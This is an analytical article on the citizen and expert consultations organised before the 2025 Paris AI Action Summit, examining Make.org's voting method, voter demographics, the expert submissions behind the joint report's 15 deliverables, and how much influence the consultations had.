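# Public and expert consultations before the Paris AI Action Summit, 2024–2025

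## How France organised outside advice for the summit

The AI Action Summit, co-chaired by France and India, brought heads of state and government, companies, researchers and civil society organisations to Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. In autumn 2024, five organisations working in partnership with the French Presidency asked outsiders what the summit should do. They ran two consultations in parallel: an online exercise in which anyone could submit proposals and vote on other people's, and a call for written contributions from experts and organisations. In December, the organisers combined the results in a report that recommended 15 "deliverables", meaning concrete products such as a fund, a standard or a commitment. How much the consultations could influence the summit depended on what France had settled before they opened and on who could decide the rest.

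### From safety to five tracks

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, industry and civil society try to agree on norms for artificial intelligence. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, dates the first to 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England and the second to 21 and 22 May 2024 in Seoul. Bletchley dealt mainly with "frontier" AI, the most capable models, and the risk that people might misuse them or lose control of them. France signed the Bletchley declaration along with 27 other countries, but was never keen on this focus on safety. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, wrote that the French government suspected safety rules would entrench the large American companies and wanted to talk about openness and innovation instead. The Seoul summit had already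 dropped "safety" from its name and added innovation and inclusion to its themes.

France divided the summit's agenda into five tracks: public interest AI (shared data, open models and tools), the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety and security became part of the trust track. The summit's new name took a while to appear in official documents. The Ministère de l'économie's *Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024 portant désignation du conseiller budgétaire et financier* (2024), an order appointing a budget adviser to the summit's secretariat, still called the event a summit on AI safety. By then the working groups for the five tracks had been meeting for some weeks.

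France also had a national interest in the wider agenda, which its organisers openly acknowledged. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, told a parliamentary committee on 5 February 2025 that one clear aim was economic: to put France and Europe on the world map of AI (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères*, 2025).

### Who prepared the decisions

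Macron put Bouverot in charge of preparing the summit in March 2024, according to AFNU (2025), the French United Nations association. Bouverot, an engineer and company director, had just co-chaired the government's AI commission and so had already endorsed a view of which AI issues mattered. In Pouget's reading, the commission's report that same month largely dismissed the gravest risks as hype.

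Five thematic envoys worked under her, one for each track:

- Martin Tisné for public interest AI
- Sana de Courcelles for the future of work
- Roxanne Varza for innovation and culture
- Guillaume Poupard for trust in AI
- Henri Verdier for global governance

Each envoy led a contact group, an official working group of governments, companies, researchers and NGOs. The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* makes these groups responsible for "jointly building the Summit's outcomes" and puts their combined membership at more than 700 participants, who met regularly from summer 2024. (techUK's *AI Action Summit*, a British trade association's running account from Paris, has more than 800. Bouverot's foreword to the press kit separately mentions 800 companies and civil society organisations that her team consulted, so one number may have slid into the other.)

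The groups differed a lot in size and make-up. The public interest AI group had more than 200 members and had met three times since June. The trust group included more than 20 states, the European Commission, about 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies. Verdier's governance group had 70 partners, with India as co-chair, and the future of work track involved almost 40 representatives. An established NGO with a place in one of these groups was much closer to the drafting than anyone who filled in an online form in September.

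A steering committee sat above the groups, with representatives from some 40 countries and international institutions and members from academia, business and civil society. It met five times, but how much power it had is less clear. According to the press kit, its task was to provide "high-level guidelines" to the five groups. In a note to EU ministers dated 26 November 2024, France instead wrote that the special envoy "regularly updates" the committee (Council of the European Union, *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council*, 2024). The second description implies less influence, and the committee's actual role was probably somewhere between the two. Some governments took part in both the committee and the working groups. Australia was one of them, according to *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from its Department of Industry, Science and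 Resources.

According to the same note, the groups had "submitted suggestions for deliverables" since June. This implies that somebody above them did the choosing, though France did not tell the ministers who or how. The note then lists three candidates for the summit's main deliverables: a global platform to help countries build AI capacity, a package on environmentally sustainable AI, and a clearer and more inclusive system of global governance. The organisers of the consultations were not due to present their summary until December, so the French team was circulating a shortlist before the joint report existed. The organisers could still hope to influence the details and perhaps to add items.

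### The other official channels

The contact groups were by invitation. The summit team offered everyone else several ways to contribute, and the press kit gives a figure for most of them.

| Channel | What people could contribute | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil society meetings | Attendance by organisations | Five meetings, more than 500 organisations |
| Road to the Summit | Preparatory events around the world | About 100 events |
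| Public Interest AI call, run by the Paris Peace Forum | Projects | About 50 selected |
| AI Convergence challenges, run by the Secretariat-General for Investment | Academic and industrial innovation | 35 challenges |
| AI for Efficiency | Successful uses of AI in businesses and public bodies | No figure |
| Citizen and expert consultations | Proposals, votes and written contributions | "Several thousand contributions" |

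Half of these channels collected work to showcase. A start-up with a medical imaging tool could enter it for the Paris Peace Forum's selection, but entering gave the start-up no say over what governments would sign. *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), a French government press release of 29 November, announced the AI Convergence challenges as a way to demonstrate the vitality of research and industry. People could use the other channels (the meetings, the Road to the Summit events and the two consultations) to argue about what the summit should do.

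The last figure in the table, "several thousand contributions", is imprecise. The platform Make.org counted 11,661 participants, 575 proposals and 121,325 votes in *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), its report on the citizen consultation. None of these totals matches the figure in the table, even after adding the 200 or so written submissions from experts. France's November note to EU ministers is even vaguer about the public's part. Its list of "avenues of contribution" includes a call for contributions from experts but omits the online vote, which had closed earlier that month.

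Partner organisations had to accept the AI Action Summit charter for side events before they could use the summit's logo. The charter's appendix on the summit's aims states that how people develop and use AI, and whether they use it at all, "should be decided in a democratic and participatory fashion". The charter required hosts of side events to send the summit team a paper on their results, but it did not require the team to respond.

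### The five organisers and what they promised

The consultations opened in mid-September 2024. Five organisations ran them:

- The Tech and Global Affairs Innovation Hub at Sciences Po, the Paris university for political science.
- The AI & Society Institute at ENS-PSL, the École normale supérieure in Paris.
- The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance and that led the expert consultation.
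- The Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), the French government's advisory council on digital matters.
- Make.org, whose platform hosted the public vote.

Their launch statement, *Launch of an Open Consultation to Engage Citizens, Academics, and Civil Society* (2024), describes the exercise as a partnership with the French Presidency and names two corporate supporters, the insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent. Make.org's project page for the citizen consultation (2024) lists a third, Fathom. Neither document states how much the supporters gave or what they received in return.

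Some of the organisers had ties to the people they were advising. CNNum belonged to the state. According to ENS-PSL's *AI Summit*, Bouverot chaired the ENS-PSL board of directors, so the official who was to receive the recommendations also presided over the institution that housed one of the bodies making them. Constance de Leusse, who spoke for the AI & Society Institute at the launch, was also affiliated with Sciences Po. I would not read too much into these ties, because there is no sign that Bouverot steered the questions or the findings, and her position may well have helped the organisers get a hearing. But the advice came from people who were partly insiders, and readers of the joint report should not treat it as fully independent.

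The launch statement promised that the consultation's organisers would publish a summary of the contributions and present it to the summit's organisers in December 2024. Make.org undertook to pass the analysed proposals and votes to the summit's working groups. Both promises came from those running the consultations and covered only the delivery of the results. The launch statement, the project page, the citizen report and the summit's press kit contain no commitment by the Presidency, the envoys or the contact groups to answer the recommendations, or even to explain which ones they had taken up.

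No published procedure linked the number of votes in this consultation to anything the summit would do, but the language around it suggested a larger role. Axel Dauchez, Make.org's president, called the opening of the summit's early phase "a democratic turning point". During voting, Make.org told visitors to its live consultation page (2024) that the more votes a proposal received, the more likely it was "to produce a real change in society".

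On 5 February 2025, five days before the summit, the French think tank Renaissance Numérique published an open letter, *Global AI governance* (2025), signed by more than 40 academics, experts and civil society figures. The signatories spoke well of the public consultation but complained that civil society is typically heard "once the decisions have been taken". One of their three requests was a "duty to respond to contributions", with clear mechanisms for reporting what became of them. They were writing about AI governance as a whole, but the Paris consultations had the same gap from the first day.

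### Was it the first of its kind?

The Future Society claimed in *Citizens and Experts Unite*, its announcement of the final report, that no previous global AI summit had included "such extensive stakeholder engagement" in its preparation. The obvious comparison is with Britain's 2023 summit.

The British government held 24 consultation events before the Bletchley summit, most with ministers present, according to its *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary last updated the day before the summit opened. Six partner bodies helped: two national academies (the Royal Society and the British Academy), the Alan Turing Institute for AI research, the national standards body, and two business networks (techUK and the Founders Forum). Hundreds of individuals, businesses and organisations attended, and more joined online question-and-answer sessions. The government had published its five objectives for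 the summit beforehand, so these discussions, like the French ones, started from an agenda the host had written.

The Future Society's claim holds on numbers when compared with the British record. The Paris consultation had 11,661 online participants, while Britain's roundtables had hundreds, and Britain held no open vote. The claim is wrong if it means that Paris was the first host to consult outsiders or to publish what they said.

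The British summary was more careful in two respects. It warned that a view it reported might come from many participants or only one, and that the events had not tested whether people agreed. It also included a short section on next steps, in which the government cited its AI Safety Institute and its Frontier AI Taskforce as ways it was already addressing some of the concerns. That reply was thin and self-serving, but the Paris organisers had not obtained a promise of even that much. The British case also shows how hard it is to establish influence. Participants wanted a shared assessment of the world's evidence on AI risk, and the Bletchley summit started work on one, but the summary does not show whether they prompted the idea or the government already had it in mind.

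The second British precedent was a panel of only 12 members of the public, with no official role. The Sortition Foundation selected them at random (Davies, *People's Panel on AI*, 2023). Connected by Data, which campaigns on data governance, organised the panel with support from the Mozilla Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, among others (Hopkins Van Mil, *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all*, 2023). Hopkins Van Mil ran the discussions. For a week the members questioned experts and attended the AI Fringe, a series of public events that complemented the government's summit.

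The People's Panel on AI presented seven recommendations on 3 November 2023, the day after the Bletchley summit ended and so too late to affect it. The recommendations, listed in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023), included a global governing body for AI that involved citizens, training for workers whose jobs would change, and a continuing national conversation with an ongoing role for the panel. Its members had also hoped to hear more at Bletchley about climate, the power of technology companies and how citizens should take part. Much of that was on the Paris agenda 15 months later, though nothing links the two. Davies closed by asking whether the public could have a greater role in setting the agenda for the next summits, in South Korea and France.

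The panel's twelve members were randomly selected and spent a week studying, though twelve people are too few to speak for a country with any statistical confidence. The Paris consultations had neither random selection nor a week of study. France was using random selection elsewhere at the time. *IA : la voie citoyenne*, by the Conseil national du numérique, records that the Conseil économique, social et environnemental (CESE), the constitutional assembly that represents organised civil society, had placed citizens drawn by lot on its temporary commission on AI. For the summit, the organisers chose reach instead and opened the vote to anyone who came across it.

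## The online citizen consultation, September to November 2024

The citizen consultation asked the public one question, "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" Make.org sorted the answers by the votes they received and published the results in its citizen report of 21 November 2024. The report lists 15 popular ideas, which most voters supported, and 9 controversial ones, on which they disagreed. Most of the popular ideas were about controlling AI or guarding against its effects, while most of the controversial ones were about using it more.

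### How a proposal became an "idea"

People had to register before submitting a proposal. Make.org's *terms of service* (2023), which cover all its consultations, limit each proposal to 140 characters and each person to 100 proposals. Moderators read each proposal before it appears on the site and aim to reply within 48 hours. They can reject proposals that break the law, advertise something, attack or promote a political party, or stray off topic. They may correct the spelling of an accepted proposal but must not change anything else. The 140-character limit leaves little room for reasons or conditions. A typical entry is "We need to use AI to simplify all administrative procedures and rules".

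Visitors could vote without an account. They could agree, disagree or stay neutral on a proposal, then add the qualifier "Favourite", "Realistic", "Obvious" or "Nonsense!". According to Make.org's results page, its algorithm classifies ideas using both votes and qualifiers. The sorting rules in the citizen report include only the votes. Neither source gives the qualifiers' weights, so outsiders cannot reproduce the classification exactly.

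The 11,661 participants cast about a fifth more votes than Make.org's target of 100,000, and moderators validated 502 of the 575 proposals. The results page gives the number of proposals as 649, with no explanation for the difference. The lower number is probably right, since Make.org's project page also gives "more than 570". The citizen report and the project page give the opening date as 16 September, while the results page and the launch statement give 18 September. Make.org had planned to close the vote on 28 October but kept it open until 4 November.

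After the vote, analysts grouped proposals that made similar points, and each group became an "idea". *The Power of Consensus*, Make.org's article on its method, says that an idea typically stands for "dozens, even hundreds of proposals", which is supposed to make the result statistically reliable. In the AI consultation, the largest group had only 56 proposals, and two of the popular ideas had five each.

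### The sorting rules

Make.org sorted individual proposals by their share of the vote:

- A proposal with more than 60% in favour went into the "consensus zone".
- A proposal with fewer than 60% in favour and more than 15% against went into the "controversy zone".
- More than 60% against meant "rejected".
- More than 40% neutral meant "low-frequency", an odd name for a proposal that left people indifferent.

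The analysts then removed borderline cases. To count towards a popular idea, a proposal needed more than 63% in favour. To count towards a controversial one, it needed fewer than 55% in favour and more than 20% against.

For example, a proposal from a participant called Maryline begins "We need to stop using AI". On the results page, 49% of its voters agreed and 39% disagreed, leaving 12% neutral. It falls in the controversy zone because support was below 60% and opposition was above 15%, and it also passes the stricter test. It therefore belongs under the controversial idea "Stop the use of AI", which covers 14 proposals.

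"Controversial" is a broad label. Make.org applies it to Maryline's proposal, which had more supporters than opponents, and to one from another participant, Paul, which 59% voted against and 28% voted for. Paul wanted hospitals to adopt AI management and decision-making tools as soon as possible to save money. The rules also set no limit on opposition to a popular proposal. One with 64% in favour and 36% against would count as popular, while one with 54% in favour, 21% against and the rest neutral would count as controversial, although a much smaller share opposed it.

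Make.org set a much higher threshold in its *Consultation citoyenne* (2020), on life after the Covid-19 crisis. A proposal counted as popular only if it had at least 90 votes and 80% support, weighted by the qualifiers. About 12% of the validated proposals passed. In the AI consultation, the 15 popular ideas contain 189 proposals, or 38% of those validated. The subjects differ, so the lower threshold may not explain the whole gap, but proposals needed less support to count as popular in 2024. The published rules for the AI consultation also include no minimum number of votes. With only 502 proposals, an 80% threshold might have left the analysts very little to group.

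### What voters backed and where they split

The citizen report arranges the ideas under six themes. The table gives the number of proposals behind each idea.

| Theme | Popular ideas | Controversial ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI education | Teach ethical use and awareness of bias (17) | Put AI in school curricula, as a subject and a tool (21); widen access to AI (10) |
| Governance and democracy | Monitor AI's expansion and define its role (34); harmonise ethics and global governance (20); safeguard democracies (13); strengthen legal frameworks (12) | Use AI to guide public policy and democratic processes (19) |
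| AI's impact on society | Limit AI to specific uses and sectors (27); manage its effects on jobs (8); protect artists and intellectual property (6) | Extend career transition programmes to everyone (14); stop using AI (14) |
| Transparency and trust | Label AI-generated content (11); secure personal data (8); fund research on bias (7) | None |
| Public interest | Develop AI for health diagnostics (6); bring AI into public services gradually (5) | Ease administrative procedures (56); tackle broad social problems (17); streamline public administration (14); simplify access to justice and its functioning (6) |
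| Environment | Limit AI's environmental impact (10); anticipate natural disasters (5) | None |

The results page gives support percentages for the top four ideas, all from the governance theme: monitoring AI's expansion (86%), global ethics and governance (85%), safeguarding democracies (84%) and stronger legal frameworks (81%). In support of these ideas, participants asked for a European or global ethics committee, regular reports on AI modelled on those of the UN's climate science panel, and a dedicated government agency to prevent malicious uses. To safeguard democracies, they wanted action against AI-generated fake news, and some wanted AI to help detect foreign interference.

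Only three popular ideas were mainly about applying AI: health diagnostics, gradual use in public services, and predicting natural disasters. Together they account for 16 of the 189 proposals. By contrast, all the controversial ideas except the call to stop using AI involved spreading the technology, applying it or helping people adapt to it.

Help with administrative procedures attracted 56 proposals, more than any other idea, but voters were divided on it. The proposal to simplify all procedures and rules tied at 43% for and 43% against. One about automatically sorting and tracking citizens' requests had more support (50% to 35%), while one that called AI a "cost killer" for certain administrations had slightly less (40% to 44%). The number of proposals is weak evidence of public demand, since one person could submit up to 100 and a few enthusiasts could have written many of the 56.

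Voters were similarly divided over AI in schools. 40% supported AI tools to help students revise and 40% opposed them, while AI training courses for secondary school teachers got 40% for and 42% against. Half of the voters accepted a major role for AI in judicial investigations and 36% objected, but only 33% agreed with using AI to help judges sentence repeat offenders and 55% objected.

The wording of a proposal, or at least its emphasis, seems to have mattered as much as its subject. Voters supported AI in public services when the proposals were gradual and kept a human role, but were divided when the aim was to cut costs or replace staff. They wanted people to learn about AI's biases but disagreed about bringing AI into lessons. On jobs, they supported protection against losses but not the idea that career changes are inevitable and companies should retrain everyone. A proposal to "build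 confidence in AI" and make it an ethical tool for everyone got 32% for and 53% against, a worse result than Maryline's proposal to stop using AI.

At a public meeting on 7 February 2025, whose proceedings the Conseil national du numérique published, Axel Dauchez of Make.org argued that participants were fairly open to AI and to its use in public services, and that their main objection was to AI replacing human decisions rather than supporting them. The votes on sentencing and hospital management fit that account well, but the votes on simpler paperwork and revision exercises ended in a tie even though neither use takes a decision away from anyone. It is more accurate to say that voters were wary of AI in public institutions generally, and warier still when it might affect decisions or jobs. At the same meeting, Alice Rousset of the City of Paris reported on the city's own consultation that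 autumn and also concluded that AI must not replace human decisions. This gives Dauchez's main point some independent support, though the participants in that consultation were also self-selected.

Readers of the citizen report also have to separate the participants' views from six background essays, one per theme, which fill much of the document. The essay on the public interest explains at some length how AI "can greatly simplify administrative procedures". It follows directly on the page that records how voters split over exactly that. (The essay on transparency cites GPT-5 as an example of current technology, nine months before OpenAI released it.)

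### Who voted, and how much the votes can bear

The participants were self-selected. According to *The Power of Consensus*, Make.org recruits people through targeted media campaigns and partner networks, so turnout depended on who saw the publicity and cared enough about AI to take part. The 86% support for monitoring AI is a share of the votes they cast, not an estimate of opinion among the French or any other population.

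The figure is also a share of votes, and some participants cast many more than others. Participants cast about ten votes each on average, so a typical participant saw around 2% of the proposals. Even if every proposal had a different author, fewer than one participant in 20 wrote one. Make.org said in 2020 that it had designed its system to stop individuals and interest groups from distorting results, but it published no check of how well this worked in the AI consultation, where anyone could vote without an account.

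Older people were over-represented. The results page compares the age profile of the votes with that of the population:

| Age | Share of votes | Share of population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16–24 | 11% | 13% |
| 25–34 | 10% | 14% |
| 35–44 | 8% | 15% |
| 45–54 | 16% | 16% |
| 55–64 | 24% | 16% |
| 65 and over | 29% | 26% |

People aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes, although they make up 42% of the population. Those aged 25 to 44 cast 18% of the votes but make up 29% of the population. Men cast 50% of the votes, women 46% and non-binary people 4%.

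The age gap cannot explain the strongest results. Even if every voter over 55 supported monitoring AI's expansion, about 70% of younger people's votes would also have to be in favour to reach 86% overall, assuming the usual mix of ages voted on those proposals. But in the close results, a modest difference between generations could turn a 43–43 tie into a clear win for either side. Make.org did not publish the votes on each idea by age, so nobody outside the company can correct for this.

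The table's benchmark population figures come from INSEE, the French national statistics office, even though the organisers had announced the consultation as open to citizens "around the world". *The Power of Consensus* later described the participants as "thousands of Europeans". The citizen report breaks participation down by gender, age and status but not by country, so readers cannot tell which description is closest. Most of the voters were probably French, since the site accepted contributions only in English and French, which shut out most of the world's population, and many of the proposals are about French or European institutions.

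Single proposals also received few votes, about 240 each on average, and some will have had fewer because Make.org's terms do not guarantee that every proposal appears equally often. With a true random sample of 240 people, the margin of error on a result near 50% would be about six percentage points either way. Maryline's ten-point lead would fall just within the range that chance could produce. So would the difference between 60% and 63%, the buffer that Make.org used to remove borderline proposals. These uncertainties are minimums, because the consultation did not use a random sample. Chance affects the results for whole ideas less, since 34 proposals represent roughly 8,000 votes, but the smallest popular ideas have only about 1,200.

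The consultation is decent evidence that people with widely differing levels of expertise, most of them probably French, would welcome more oversight of AI. It does not reliably show which of the popular ideas they preferred, and the top four were within five points of each other.

### The case for common ground, and what it leaves out

Make.org deliberately looks for agreement. It argues on its project page that change in society "can only come from common ideas" and that involving people in shared ideas is the best way to handle disagreement in a fragmented society. *The Power of Consensus* expands on this case, arguing that when politics is polarised and people distrust institutions, finding what they agree on gives governments and organisations something they can act on. There is also a practical reason to seek agreement before a summit, since dozens of governments have to sign the same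 text and a proposal that already splits the public is a bad place to begin. An open vote is also cheap and quick, and it can reach thousands of people who would never write a submission. To its credit, Make.org published the disagreements alongside the agreements.

But consultations that look for agreement tend to favor vague proposals. "Monitor the expansion of AI and better define its role in society" is easy to support because it doesn't specify who would do the monitoring, what powers they would have or what it would cost. Voters also didn't have to choose between proposals. They could support both limiting AI's environmental impact and developing it for health care without considering that the second might make the first harder, which left the trade-offs to whoever drafted the summit's decisions.

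Voting also records a position without the reason for it. Someone who clicked "disagree" on AI for administrative procedures may have opposed any use of AI by the state, or may only have wanted the right to speak to a person when the system made a mistake. A safeguard could address only the second objection. Stanford FSI, the university's institute for international studies, reported a similar example from a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Participants preferred to keep agents to low-risk tasks and were cautious about medicine and finance. In discussion, however, they were open to those riskier uses if they had privacy protections or control over the agent, such as having to approve an action before it went through. Make.org's voters could express such a condition only if someone had written it into a proposal.

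Discussion can change the participants as well. Martine D., one of the citizens on CESE's AI commission, told the February meeting that she had been somewhat apprehensive about such a complex subject, and that hearing witnesses and sharing experience had been formative. She had time to work through the subject, while online voters responded to single-sentence proposals by clicking one of three buttons.

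Davies and Tennison (2025), in *The Participatory Turn*, judged the result more favourably. They credited the online participants with "robust proposals for the summit agenda", though their own definition of participation requires an "informed, meaningful, and powerful say", and the vote included no step for informing participants. Tim Davies had worked on the British people's panel in 2023, so he knew the alternative well. The two methods can be combined. An open vote can show which subjects people care about and where they disagree, and a smaller group drawn by lot can then spend several days discussing the disagreements. The 56 proposals on administrative procedures would have been a good first subject for such a group.

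The Paris organisers had less than two months between the end of the vote and their December deadline, and announced no such second stage for the public. At the summit, a new coalition presented plans for a more ambitious format. According to Democracy Without Borders, the coalition aimed to involve 10,000 citizens from more than 100 countries in 2025 and 2026 through local dialogues and a global deliberative poll, in which people answer questions before and after discussing them.

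## The expert consultation and the joint report, September 2024 to January 2025

While the public voted on Make.org, The Future Society used a second platform to collect written contributions from academics, research institutes and civil society organisations. The joint report drew on both consultations, but the experts supplied much of the practical detail in its 15 deliverables.

### Who wrote in

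The organisers' launch statement invited contributions on the summit's main themes, in English or French, by 15 November. That gave the experts 11 days more than the voters eventually had. The invitation did not mention companies, which already had seats in the contact groups. *Call for academic papers* (2024), a notice from the Institut français, France's cultural centre in Denmark, described the exercise mainly as a request for research.

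The Future Society counts more than 200 "leading voices" from universities, nonprofits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. OpenMined's *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* gives the figure as more than 200 expert organisations. OpenMined, one of the contributors, works on ways to examine AI systems while protecting private data and trade secrets. The difference matters a little because a union speaks for more people than a professor does. Participation from five continents also doesn't show that the group was geographically balanced, since nearly everyone could still have been European.

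In describing how 200 submissions became 15 deliverables, The Future Society's summary mentions "structured dialogue and in-depth analysis" and says that the team looked for detail on how to carry out proposals and coordinate the people involved. It mentions no vote or ranking by the contributors, and it reports "strong support" for accountability measures without saying how many contributors supported them. Make.org's sorting rules, by contrast, were flawed but public. A proposal's inclusion among the 15 deliverables is therefore evidence that the drafters thought it worth recommending, but not that most contributors wanted it.

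The drafters also had only 24 days between the deadline and the first presentation of results on 9 December. To read every submission before drafting anything, they would have had to read more than eight a day, including weekends.

The joint report did not rank the items on its list, so readers could choose which to emphasize. Renaissance Numérique (2025), which built a later survey partly on the consultation, names risk thresholds, corporate accountability and the inclusion of civil society as the consultation's main concerns. Someone who worked on energy or schools could have picked three others.

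### Five priorities and what they would have required

The joint report set five priorities: global governance with a real role for civil society and poorer countries, shared standards for safe AI, AI education for everyone, environmental sustainability, and AI in the public interest. Four roughly match France's tracks on governance, trust, work and public interest AI, which is unsurprising because the organisers had asked for contributions on the summit's themes. The environment had no separate track, although France's November shortlist included a package on sustainable AI. The remaining French track, innovation and culture, matches none of the priorities.

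The Future Society and OpenMined name eight deliverables between them. The last three rows of the table are demands that The Future Society describes but does not title. OpenMined explains the report card, auditing standards, joint testing and the AI Commons at some length. For the other items, the right-hand column gives what the title or short description implies.

| Deliverable | What it would have required |
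| --- | --- |
| AI Corporation Commitments Report Card | Someone to check whether companies keep the promises they made at earlier summits |
| Global AI Auditing Standards | International standards for risk evaluation before release, monitoring afterwards, independent audits and safety reporting |
| Collaborative Testing Framework for the AI Safety Institute Network | Common test protocols for the national institutes that evaluate advanced AI, and a strong coordinating arm |
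| AI Commons | Ways for citizens, especially from marginalised communities, to help shape how AI is developed and used |
| International Scientific Cooperation on AI Risks | Joint work by scientists from different countries on the evidence about risks |
| Global AI Education and Critical Thinking Initiative | An international programme that teaches people to question AI as well as use it |
| International Task Force on labour market disruption | A group of countries or institutions to prepare for job losses and changes |
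| GreenAI Leaderboard | A public ranking by environmental performance, with data to support it |
| Thresholds for oversight | Agreement on the point at which a system needs closer control |
| Mandatory efficiency standards | Binding rules on the resources AI uses |
| Mechanisms for participation | A lasting role in governance for civil society and the Global South |

That leaves at least four of the 15 that neither summary identifies. Some probably belong to the public interest priority, for which The Future Society lists promising fields (healthcare, climate action and fighting disinformation) but no specific product.

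The report card looks like the easiest item to deliver. Sixteen AI developers had agreed in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, according to *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Any competent organisation could therefore grade those frameworks in February without asking governments to sign anything. Auditing standards are much harder to deliver because governments and standards bodies would have to agree on what auditors check, and companies would have to give auditors access.

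It is less clear what the scientific cooperation would have added. An international group of scientists had presented an interim report on AI safety in Seoul, and the full version came out in January 2025 with the backing of 30 countries, the UN and the EU (Bello, 2025, *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*). A new body might have widened that work, made it permanent or duplicated it.

### Two submissions

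OpenMined says its submission "inspired" four of the deliverables, the same four it explains in detail. If so, one contributor out of more than 200 inspired over a quarter of the list. The claim is plausible for the report card, because OpenMined had suggested ways to verify companies' commitments without exposing sensitive information, which is its speciality. OpenMined is less likely to have been the only source of the idea for auditing standards, an obvious request that other contributors probably made too.

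OpenMined's description of the joint testing deliverable was written or revised after the consultation closed, so the deliverable was not simply copied from a submission. The description refers to priorities that the safety institutes set at their meeting in San Francisco, and the institutes' mission statement is dated 21 November, six days after the deadline for contributions. OpenMined could still have proposed joint testing before the deadline, since the American government had announced the meeting in September.

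Another submission came from the University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, which reproduced it in *Priorities for the 2025 French AI Action Summit*. The submission covered the future of work, AI's environmental impact and trust. It advocated a "socio-technical" approach, which considers how AI systems affect people across society as well as how well the systems perform. The joint report touches on all three themes in its labour task force, two environmental measures and auditing standards.

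The similarities between the submissions and the summit's outcomes prove little about influence. Work and trust were already the names of two summit tracks, so many contributors must have written about them, and the Centre does not claim credit for any deliverable in its abstract. Tracing an idea to its source would require comparing all the submissions and finding a proposal that only one of them made. OpenMined's verification methods might be distinctive enough to trace this way, unlike a general concern about jobs.

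### "Constructive vigilance"

The organisers described the attitude they found in both consultations as "constructive vigilance". According to The Future Society, participants preferred to use AI in particular areas where it had proved its value and people could manage the risks, rather than everywhere. At the February meeting recorded by the Conseil national du numérique, Constance de Leusse said that experts and citizens agreed on most aspirations and solutions, and that this showed citizens had good instincts.

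Her claim holds up better for aspirations than for solutions. Some expert deliverables do resemble ideas from *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*. Participants had asked for regular scientific reports on AI, which is similar to the scientific cooperation. One popular idea included an international virtual laboratory to test AI security, which is similar to joint testing by safety institutes. Another included public debates on where AI should and should not develop, which an AI Commons might hold as part of its work.

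But nobody voted on a report card, a set of risk thresholds or a GreenAI Leaderboard. The citizen report's environmental proposals are to raise public awareness, improve data centres and debate whether AI's benefits justify its impact. One strand includes stopping AI's development if it became too harmful. The Future Society nonetheless writes that "participants" supported the leaderboard and mandatory efficiency standards, which readers could easily take to include the voters on Make.org.

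Some deliverables also covered subjects that had divided the voters, such as AI in schools and retraining. Voters' support for a global education initiative would have depended on what it taught, and a labour task force that mostly recommended retraining would have disappointed many of them.

The 11 documented items also omit popular ideas for labelling AI-generated content, protecting artists' work, securing personal data and banning AI from particular fields. Such bans were one of the largest popular ideas. The four unidentified deliverables may cover some of these ideas, but they cannot cover all of them in any depth.

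"Constructive vigilance" fairly describes the majority view on Make.org. It is also broad enough for almost anyone to accept, including an AI company that wants customers to trust its products. It is least accurate for the people who wanted to stop AI. On Make.org's results page, a proposal to ban AI outright had slightly more supporters than opponents.

### From the December presentation to the summit

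Make.org's citizen report came out first, on 21 November. The organisers presented the combined findings on 9 December at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, during the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, an annual conference that The Future Society organises. Anyone could watch the live stream. The full joint report followed, along with a four-page summary. The organisers took the results to the summit envoys and the working groups that month, as they had promised.

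The list may not have been final on 9 December. ECNL, a European organisation that works on nonprofit law, wrote that the Roundtable's more than 100 participants were there partly to propose objectives and deliverables for the summit. They would have had a chance to add to the list three weeks after the written contributors had finished their work on it.

The summit was then nine weeks away, with Christmas in between, and the French team already had its own shortlist. Governments could not have funded a completely new international institution and agreed on who would run it in that time unless they were already planning one.

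Smaller changes were still possible. The envoys could have added a GreenAI Leaderboard to the sustainability package, or given civil society a defined role in any governance system they were drafting. They could have asked companies to submit their safety frameworks early enough for someone to compare them. Two safety institutes could have tested the same model and presented their results in Paris. These changes needed a willing envoy and a few cooperative partners, but did not need dozens of governments to reopen a negotiated text.

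The envoys also had other sources of advice on the same subjects. The OECD ran its own expert survey and public consultation on risk thresholds, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on its AI policy site. If thresholds were discussed at the summit, that alone would not show that the joint report was the reason.

### Advice by other routes

The most formal French contribution came from the CESE, the assembly of organised civil society, which adopted an opinion on AI on 14 January 2025 by 99 votes to 10, with 22 abstentions. CESE's *La contribution de la société civile au Sommet pour l'action* (2025) called this opinion "the contribution of civil society to the summit", although the joint report had included work from 200 other contributors a month earlier.

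The CESE opinion had a better claim to careful deliberation. The CESE referred the subject to its commission in June 2024, which gave the members seven months to work on it. They included trade unions, employers and environmental associations, as well as ten citizens chosen by lot who took part for several months. The two rapporteurs were Erik Meyer, an official of the railway union SUD-Rail, and Marianne Tordeux Bitker, who handled public affairs for the start-up association France Digitale. For both of them to endorse the opinion, the members must have debated it fairly seriously.

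The 32 recommendations rest on four criteria that the CESE treats as inseparable: respect for the planet's limits, social progress, economic interests, and fundamental rights. Meyer and Tordeux Bitker (2025), in *Pour une intelligence artificielle au service de l’intérêt général*, overlap with the joint report on auditing, the environment, work and education, but they are usually more exact about who should act:

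- The European AI Office should carry out regular, independent and public audits of AI systems.
- Nobody should build a data centre before a study of its environmental and social effects, including its real water use.
- A "frugal AI" label should go to services whose providers have shown that a less resource-hungry solution would not do the job.
- Unions and employers should negotiate a national agreement on how companies introduce AI.

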